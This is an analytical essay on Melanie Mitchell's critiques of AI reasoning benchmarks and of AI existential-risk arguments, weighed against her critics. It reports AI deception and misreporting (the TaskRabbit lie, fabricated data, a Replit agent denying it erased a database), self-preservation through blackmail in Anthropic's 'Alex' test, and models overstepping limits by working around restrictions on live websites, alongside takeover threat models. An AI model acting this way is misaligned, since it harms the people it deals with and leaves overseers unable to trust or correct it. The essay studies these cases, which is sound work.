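Most AI benchmarks ignore these principles, in Mitchell's view. The questions, or very similar ones, may be in a model's training data. Developers usually report one accuracy figure without checking whether the model gives the same answer twice or can handle small changes to the question. And a test that predicts ability in people, such as a medical licensing exam, may not do so for a system with a vast memory. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) offers some support, showing that models' ARC scores correlate poorly with users' preferences and with performance on everyday language tasks.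 But this finding also limits what Mitchell can conclude from her own work, because it suggests that failure on ARC-like puzzles is also weak evidence about a model's usefulness.

### Early experiments: ConceptARC and altered alphabets

ARC puzzles often combine several ideas, so a solver can get one right without being able to use any of the ideas elsewhere. For *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) chose 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and wrote ten puzzles for each. In one "sameness" puzzle, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another, only the lines with the same orientation. Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 in all. The results cover 415 people, who got three guesses per grid, and exclude another 67 who failed the easiest puzzles or gave no sensible explanation of their answers.

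People averaged about 91%, with scores from 83% to 97% depending on the concept. OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged about 19%, with scores from 3% to 33%. The winner of a 2020 ARC contest, a program that searched through combinations of 142 handwritten grid operations, averaged about 51%. GPT-4 could not do most of these puzzles as text. These results don't measure today's models, and two years later OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the same grids right with a single guess.

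In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings like those in Copycat. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024; journal publication 2025), Lewis and Mitchell tested this claim by changing the problems in ways that should not matter to someone who understands them. They made up new alphabets for the letter strings. In one, b and u swap places, so that u follows a and b follows t. If "a u c d" changes to "a u c e", then "q r s t" should change to "q r s b". Other alphabets reordered up to 20 letters or replaced letters with symbols.

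On the simplest problems, 263 people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 45%, and both did much worse on the unfamiliar alphabets than on the ordinary one. On harder problems these differences shrank because everyone did badly. With three extra complications, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and people on grids of digits with one missing entry. GPT-4 did better on the original version, scoring 81% to people's 72%. When the gap could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. But when symbols replaced the digits, GPT-4 still scored 79%. Neither memorised answers nor a fully general skill easily explains these results. In a third test, on matching stories with the same causal structure, GPT-4's choice depended partly on which candidate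 came first.

Webb's group replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered alphabets mainly tested counting. When GPT-4 could run code to count positions in the alphabet, it reached roughly human accuracy. This is a good reply, and it relies on Mitchell's own distinction between performance and competence. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet, but doing that in isolation is easier than doing it in the middle of a problem. Their experiments showed that three GPT models were brittle without tools, but not that GPT-4 was unable to recognize the analogy.

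### Checking the stated rule

The 2025 study that recorded Claude's "second smallest" rule first appeared as *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*. Beger and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, asking them to state their rule as well as give the answer. With text input and a medium reasoning budget, o3 got 77% of the grids right, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. People had got 73% right on their first guess.

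The team then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong. When their grids were correct, o3 gave the intended rule 73% of the time, Gemini 72% and Claude 80%. People did so 91% of the time, excluding rules that were missing or too unclear to judge. The models' rules also referred to cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and to objects and shapes less often.

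The human comparison has two problems. First, the team could not classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would fall to 74% and the difference from o3 would vanish. Second, people saw colours while the models saw numbers, so people could not use numerical shortcuts, and nobody has tested whether they would. The number codes do not seem to be the whole explanation, though, since o3 stated the intended rule for only 70% of its correct grids when it worked from images.

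The shortcuts matter because, judging by the study's figures, they work less well on new grids than the intended rules do. When o3 stated the intended rule for a text puzzle, its grid was right about 96% of the time, compared with only about 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Gemini's figures are almost the same. This seems to me the best evidence in Mitchell's work that shortcuts are worse than concepts, not just different from them.

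With images, by contrast, accuracy understated the models' abilities. Even with programming tools, o3 got only 29% of grids right from pictures, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini got 6% right and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often identified the rule but misread the size of the grid or the position of an object.

The rules the models stated matched the grids in over 90% of cases, which makes them a reasonable guide to how a model reached its answer, though not proof. When the team ran each model three times on a sample of puzzles, the type of rule stayed the same in all three runs only a little over half the time, so a model may not have a settled way of solving a given puzzle.

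The team also ran a small test on the newer GPT-5.2, replacing the numbers that stand for colours with symbols such as ? and @. Its accuracy on ARC's public evaluation puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The change should make no difference to the puzzles, so GPT-5.2 had probably adapted to the usual format in training. But it kept most of its accuracy on the original ARC, so familiarity with the format explains only part of its score there.

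### Five uses of one rule

In *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five models from that year. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", Marina Mancoridis and colleagues' term for success on a test that hides a failure to understand. *PotARCin* argues that anyone who has really learned a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. For each of 400 public ARC puzzles, the models had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The team also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, that no model could have seen.

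| Model | Public ARC: correct grid | Public ARC: all five uses | P-ARC: correct grid | P-ARC: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

Part of the fall comes from requiring a model to pass all five uses. A model that passed each use 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. To separate this effect from real inconsistency, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different uses, and in 20.2% of trials with one use repeated five times. Much of what the benchmark detects is therefore ordinary unreliability, and the variety of uses adds a modest amount.

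Beger and colleagues put more weight on self-contradiction. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another task, the program agreed with the mistaken answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The rates at which models made mistakes after writing a correct program are more useful. By the study's counts, they misjudged about 7% of pairs, got about 10% of the backward problems wrong, and produced a faulty new pair about 16% of the time. These are real lapses, since the models had already written the rule in code, but each task began in a fresh conversation, so a model could not consult its own program.

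The study has no human scores, which is its largest gap. Two or three colleagues tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them found the correct grid. Nobody measured how often people can manage all five uses of a rule, and many people cannot write a program. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, which can affect scores a lot. Claude's score on all five uses fell from 38% to 22% without its thinking budget. The results show that a high ARC score overstated how reliably these five models could use a rule under those conditions. They don't show whether people would do better, or how the stronger models of late 2026 would do.

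### The rise in scores

While Mitchell's group was refining these tests, models were getting much better at the official ones. The winning program in 2020 solved 21% of ARC's hidden puzzles. Soon after the 2024 contest, a version of o3 reached 88% on a similar set, costing nearly $5,000 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

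ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be much harder. It consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with a panel of people (Januschewsky, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported at the March 2026 launch that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored under 1%.

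Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and lets it carry notes forward. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models it scored 99.9%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the test. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It again used an adapted harness. With the standard one it scored 70.3%, according to results from the foundation that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

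Constantin (2026) treats the gap as a reason to discount OpenAI's number in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. I think this goes too far. If the adapted harness only helps the model keep track of what it has already learned, the higher score may be the better measure of its competence, just as it was fair to let GPT-4 count with code. If the harness supplies hints about the games, the lower score is the better measure. Even 70% is an enormous increase from under 1% eight months earlier.

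ARC-AGI-3 is also harder to pass with the kind of shortcut that works on a single grid, because a player has to act on its theory of the game and see whether it holds. ARC Prize found some evidence of how GPT-6 Astra does this. The model kept compact symbolic notes on how each game worked, including the lengths of moving parts and what each control did. Gary Marcus, a critic of LLMs who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that the key question is how robust the ability is, which Mitchell's methods are well suited to answering.

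### What defenders of the models can reply

People use shortcuts too. In the 2025 study, about 9% of people's classifiable rules for correct grids were unintended or wrong, and the horse's audience in 1904 also missed a false pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet, and notes that human participants often get instructions, practice and attention checks while models get a bare prompt. This criticism applies to some of Mitchell's experiments and weakens the contrast between people and machines. But it doesn't explain why accuracy fell when only the surface of a problem changed, because those tests compared each model with itself.

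Another reply is that failures in old models tend to disappear in new ones. Later results count strongly against treating GPT-4's 19% on ConceptARC as a lasting limit. Mitchell complains that people use speculation about the future to dismiss careful studies of current systems, and she is right that a finding about GPT-4 remains true of GPT-4. But her broader claim is about LLMs in general, and it holds only if the failures persist. So far they have persisted in a weaker form. Each generation passes the earlier test, and her group then finds a more demanding one that it fails. This could mean that the models still lack something, or that no level of ability would satisfy the testers.

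The reply I find most interesting is that a non-human method might generalise perfectly well. ARC puzzles usually allow more than one rule, and the "intended" rule is only the one the puzzle's writer had in mind. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be valuable, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, unintended rules failed on nearly half the new grids. It is an open question whether the same is true of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, but its score of 100% on games it had to work out for itself suggests that its methods, human or not, generalise much better.

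### A test that would separate the two views

If Mitchell is right, a model should lose more accuracy than people do when a problem changes but its underlying concept stays the same. Her opponents would expect a strong current model to lose no more than people do, even if its rules sound strange.

To test this, researchers would write new puzzles after the models' training had ended and include cases where the likely shortcuts give a different answer from the concept, like the row of cyan, blue and yellow. People who had never seen the puzzles would get the same examples, practice and number of attempts as the models, and both could take notes and use tools. Both would then try versions with new symbols for the colours, larger grids, and pictures instead of text, and would also be asked to find the mistake in someone else's answer. This last task would be hard, since the models tested on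 P-ARC accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong answers that people had written.

An altered puzzle may be harder than the original, and the test would have to allow for that. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a *Nature* study in which researchers profile each model's abilities and use the profile to predict its results on unfamiliar tasks. They think many disputes about AI reasoning arise because tests demand different levels of the same abilities. If the profile predicted a model's scores on both the original and altered puzzles, there would be little reason to suspect hidden shortcuts. If the model did much worse than predicted on changes that gave people little trouble, that would support Mitchell.

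The researchers should repeat the test on each new generation of models, using new alterations each time. If models pass only the kinds of alteration published in earlier rounds, training is probably covering more cases without producing general concepts. If they also pass new kinds on the first attempt, it would be hard to argue that they lack the concepts in any sense that affects what they can do.

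## Mitchell's case against AI as an existential threat, and the replies

An existential threat is one that could end humanity or damage civilisation beyond recovery. Mitchell has argued since 2019 that AI does not pose one. Her view rests partly on her low opinion of what machines can do, but she also makes arguments about goals, common sense and the resilience of societies that would still matter if AI became far more capable than she expects.

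### A superintelligence with no common sense

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in the book *Human Compatible* that people might build a machine cleverer than themselves and give it the wrong goal. Russell imagined a climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the way to do it is to get rid of people. Mitchell (2019), in the *New York Times* essay *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, answered that such a machine makes little sense. It would have to surpass people in "general wisdom and social skills", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires, and still not see what is wrong with killing everyone to fix the climate.

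The essay already relied on her view that intelligence can't be separated from emotions and a sense of self. She expected general intelligence in machines to take "many decades, if not centuries". If it came, she argued, its goals would develop gradually through living in human society, along with the values and social judgement that restrain them. She admitted she couldn't prove this.

She supported it with Hofstadter's question of whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. Hofstadter guessed that it might not, since people's neurons constantly do elaborate calculations, yet nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill. This has turned out half right. An LLM has no direct access to the adding circuits of the chips it runs on, but it can quickly write and run a short program. So it combines a command of language with a computer's speed and precision, which Mitchell thought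 implausible.

Mitchell and Russell debated the motion *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* in a February 2021 Munk Debates podcast episode of the same name. According to the Computing Community Consortium, Russell compared an AI with a fixed objective to King Midas. He said that a system whose only objective is to maximise clicks on a web page takes nothing else into account. Mitchell replied that superintelligence was far off, and that the risks to work on were surveillance, racial and gender bias, and untrustworthy systems. She also said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe for some simple task would lack the common sense that people have, so it would be wrong to call it superhuman.

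*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the two meant different things by "intelligence". Russell meant the power to steer the future towards a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being responsive and helpful, as when people call a dog intelligent. If so, Russell's machine may be just as dangerous even if Mitchell refuses to call it intelligent.

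Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, makes the same objection more precisely. Common sense includes both facts, such as mice being smaller than elephants, and norms, such as not murdering a friend to take his things. High-functioning sociopaths know the norms but aren't motivated by them. Byrnes, who believes the risk of extinction is substantial, expects AI to be like this unless researchers make a special effort and find new technical ideas.

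This is a good answer to Mitchell's claim that general intelligence *cannot* exist without decent values, but it shows only that a capable and callous machine is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Mitchell can also point out that LLMs usually grasp what a request means, which makes the literal-minded climate machine look less plausible now than it did in 2019. But experiments on whether models act on that understanding are less reassuring.

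### The vote in Toronto

The larger debate took place on 22 June 2023 at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Their opponents were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had led a public call for a pause in AI development.

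Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing and a win for Mitchell's side. Karl von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* why the count is doubtful. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and it is unknown how many did. The organisers first reported 61% in favour, then changed the figure to 64%, so a majority of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat. A swing of three points could easily come from who bothered to answer the email.

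Mitchell and LeCun opposed the motion for different reasons. In interviews that The Hub recorded before the debate, LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has designed it to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He said engineers would start with systems less clever than people, test them in isolation, and give them no drive to dominate. If they couldn't make the technology safe, they wouldn't build it. Mitchell argued that the kind of AI that could threaten humanity is not in prospect.

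Each position has a weak point. LeCun told The Hub that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", and would remain so if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, which LeCun doubted. LeCun also bet that they would disappear within five years. That period ends in mid-2028, but so far companies have kept building on LLMs. Mitchell's position depends on timing. Byrnes thinks nobody should be 99% sure that a development in AI is more than thirty years away, and adds that if astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit the earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat today. Mitchell told The Hub that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. "Not in prospect" is harder to defend than it was in 2023, because recent progress has been faster than most forecasters expected.

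### Goals without desires

Mitchell's most direct argument in Toronto was that AI systems "have no desires" and no agency of their own. She argued that they are tools, and that people who see them as more are projecting. In a 2025 review for the TLS, she listed things an LLM arguably lacks, including a sense of self, motivations, feelings and any "survival imperatives".

Bengio's reply doesn't require any of these. For almost any goal, an agent does better if it continues to exist until it has achieved the goal. Self-preservation is therefore a useful subgoal even if nobody gave it to the agent, and so is control over its surroundings, including people. Pleasing or deceiving people may then help the agent. A chess program similarly protects its queen without any attachment to it, because keeping the queen helps the program win. The argument applies only if the system pursues some goal fairly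 consistently over time. A chatbot waiting for a question hardly does this, but an agent that works on a project for days comes much closer.

Two sets of evidence bear on this, and Mitchell has written about both.

When OpenAI released GPT-4, Joseph Cox reported for Vice that the model had got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out software. GPT-4 had told the worker that it was a person with a visual impairment. Mitchell looked into the story and told The Hub that it was badly misleading, because GPT-4 had no access to the web and couldn't hire anyone. She said a human experimenter had suggested using TaskRabbit and typed everything in. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the evaluation, published a log in which the model issues commands, such as which words to type into a form. This fits Mitchell's account that a human carried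 them out.

As Mitchell pointed out, GPT-4 didn't act alone, and the experimenter gave it a good deal of help. But the model lied about having poor eyesight without being told to. The human go-between she stressed is also no longer necessary, because companies now give agents direct access to browsers and email.

She discussed deception at more length in *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, a column for *Science*. Mitchell (2025) begins with a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website and got perfectly formatted data that it had made up. She then describes a test by Anthropic in which models played "Alex", an AI with the ultimate goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness, at an invented company. Alex read emails showing that the chief executive was having an affair and planned to replace Alex with a system that had a different goal. By Mitchell's account, the models threatened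 the executive in nearly all cases.

She thinks two features of training explain this better than any fear of being shut down. Models learn from human text to play whatever role the prompt sets up, and an AI that attacks people to save itself is a stock character of science fiction. Human raters then reward pleasant, helpful answers, so models learn to flatter people and to invent results to please them. Anthropic's own caveats support the first point. Its researchers said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", as Fortune (2025) reported, and they suspected that the emails about the affair worked like Chekhov's gun, a detail that has to be used because it is in the story. IFLScience reports that Anthropic has since blamed the blackmail on science fiction's portrayal of AI.

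This explanation is convincing, and it makes the rate of blackmail in such tests a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. But it offers little reassurance, because an agent playing a rogue AI with a real email account would still send the executive a real threat. Mitchell seems to see this, and in practice her position is close to Bengio's. She ends the column by saying that the risks are already serious and that AI systems must stay under human control, and she cites with approval a paper's argument that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

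Ordinary use has produced milder cases. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a coding agent from Replit erased a live database and then denied it. Common Dreams describes an agent that repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard and made up a dataset to back the claim. Both cases fit Mitchell's account of systems trained to please. They also show that software can do harm and hide it without wanting anything in the human sense.

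### Bad actors and layers of protection

When asked which of her opponents' scenarios worried her most, Mitchell said the use of AI by bad actors was "the only plausible one", but she still didn't think they could use it to destroy humanity. Drawing on complexity science, she argued that complex systems are resilient as well as fragile. In her view, society's institutions and technologies form layers that protect people from sudden shocks, and an attacker would have to get through all of them.

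The strength of the argument depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose there are five layers and each stops nine attacks out of ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 100,000 gets through. But if all five rely on the same software and a single flaw opens them all, one in ten gets through. Layers work well against accidents, which strike at random, but less well against an opponent who looks for the common flaw, and AI is getting better at finding flaws.

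Complex systems can also fail in cascades. In August 2003, a few overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. Their load moved to other lines, which overloaded in turn, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Most had it back within a couple of days, so the case shows both fragility and resilience. It would be hard to predict which would prevail in a worse crisis, and that is a reason to distrust confident reassurance as much as confident predictions of doom.

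Her argument is much stronger about extinction than about catastrophe. Killing everyone is extremely difficult because people live in so many places and ways, and civilisation could recover from a disaster far worse than any in living memory. Tegmark answers that an advanced AI could do the research for a weapon that nobody could make today. LeCun expected that "the good people" would have more powerful AI than the bad people. Byrnes objects that this fails if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI that reliably stays on anyone's side.

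Regulation is one of the layers, and Mitchell has become less confident in it. In 2023 she was "very optimistic" about government efforts to regulate AI and agreed that governments would manage it as they had managed genetic engineering. In the 2025 column she wrote that keeping AI under human control would probably conflict with the commercial interests of most AI companies and with the political climate in the United States, where competitiveness came before any regulation. This must weaken her argument from resilience, though she didn't discuss the effect.

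Tegmark also described how people could lose control to AI without a rogue machine or a malicious person. Companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that don't, until people no longer controlled anything important. Mitchell answered that AI wouldn't become capable and autonomous enough to replace every aspect of what people do. But Tegmark's scenario only requires AI to make the important decisions. In 2026 Mitchell told Riley that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had been prescient in the 1960s and 1970s to worry that people would trust these systems too much and give up control to them. She regards this as a serious harm, but not one that would lead to extinction.

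### Distraction and metaphor

Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements in Toronto that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as misinformation and bias. Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026), where he says the constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" makes the situation worse.

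Byrnes objects that the distraction argument assumes the answer to the question under debate. People should pay attention to extinction risk if AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within fifty years, as Byrnes believes, but not if the chance is negligible. Byrnes adds that the same logic would make climate change a distraction from obesity. Present harms and existential risk also overlap, because large neural networks are hard to inspect whether the worry is a biased recommendation or an agent out of control.

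Mitchell's case is stronger when she checks particular claims. In 2023 people often said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction through loss of control over AI. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, Mitchell looked up the survey and found that only 162 people out of 4,271 had answered that question. "Half of AI researchers" was therefore 81 people. That makes the statistic weak, but it gives no reason to think the true risk is low. Two of her other remarks are about people rather than evidence, and although they may be true, they don't bear on whether the danger is real. In a 2022 passage quoted by Mind Matters (2022), she wrote that to outsiders the effort to align AI with human values "looks something like a religion". She also told The Hub that it is "great marketing" to call one's product powerful enough to destroy humanity.

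In a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that the metaphor people choose for LLMs affects the law. They can think of an LLM as an individual agent with a mind, or as a cultural technology like the library, the printing press or the market, which gives people access to what others have learned. If governments see AI as a tool, they might regulate its uses as they do medical devices and cars. If they see it as an agent that may go "rogue", they will want stricter measures, such as limits on the computing power used in training, or proof that a system won't deceive people. She told Riley that politicians believe talk of devious, scheming AI and are "making policy around that".

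The metaphor of a library suits a chatbot that answers questions. It suits an agent much less well, because an agent can take harmful actions, such as erasing a customer's database. Whether AI is a tool or an agent may also matter less in practice than Mitchell suggests. Tegmark's model for AI regulation was the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Regulators could demand such evidence for a tool as easily as for an agent, without deciding whether it has a mind.

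### The incidents of 2026

The dispute intensified sharply in the second half of 2026. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) opened by saying that AI "going rogue" had stopped being science fiction that summer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen is more afraid of what people will do to each other with AI, which is close to Mitchell's view.

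A month later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions Claude models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

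According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These incidents count against Mitchell's claim that AI systems have no agency, at least in any sense that matters for safety. A model that finds a way round an obstacle is pursuing a goal, whether or not it feels anything. Bengio's argument predicts such behaviour. However, the incidents don't show models trying to preserve themselves or gain power, and one would also expect models to work around restrictions if their training rewarded finishing the task.

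The evidence on resilience is mixed. The police site marked the false tip as spam, so an ordinary safeguard worked. But two months passed before anyone detected and reported what had happened, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. OpenAI's pause gives some support to LeCun's belief that engineers will stop when something looks dangerous, though it lasted only eleven days.

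In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Mitchell gives a very similar explanation of why chatbots lie. She and Christiano largely agree about the fault in the training, but disagree about how serious its consequences could be. Christiano's three-year timeframe, like Hubinger's 10%, is a judgement by someone who knows the systems well, not a measurement.

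### What would change minds

Harm doesn't require human-like desire, but an *existential* threat would take much more than the incidents of 2026 involved. A system, or many copies of it, would have to pursue a harmful course for a long time, in situations unlike its training, against people trying to stop it. Mitchell's doubts about how well models cope with novelty support her conclusion, but only as long as those doubts remain justified.

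Researchers could test her explanation of the blackmail results with the methods she recommends for testing reasoning. They could drop Alex, leave out the affair, and give the model a dull job with no mention of its survival. They could also train a model on text without stories about rogue AI. If models stopped resisting replacement under these conditions, role-play would be a sufficient explanation. Mitchell would have good reason to accept Bengio's explanation if they kept resisting across many different jobs and prompts.

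Christiano's estimate should also fall if companies gave agents longer tasks and wider access over several years and the agents worked around restrictions less and less often. The agents would have to behave well when they had no sign that anyone was watching, since a model that games its grading would do well in any test it recognised. Passing November 2029 without a takeover should lower his estimate too. Exercises in which experts used AI, with permission, to attack the defences of hospitals or power companies would show whether the layers Mitchell relies on fail separately or together.

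No experiment can give a precise probability of extinction. Byrnes thinks Mitchell asks for too much here, and compares the situation to seeing a fleet of alien spaceships get closer every year. Nobody would have a tested model of what the aliens would do, but it would be foolish to call the danger negligible for that reason. Mitchell could reply that everyone can see the spaceships coming.
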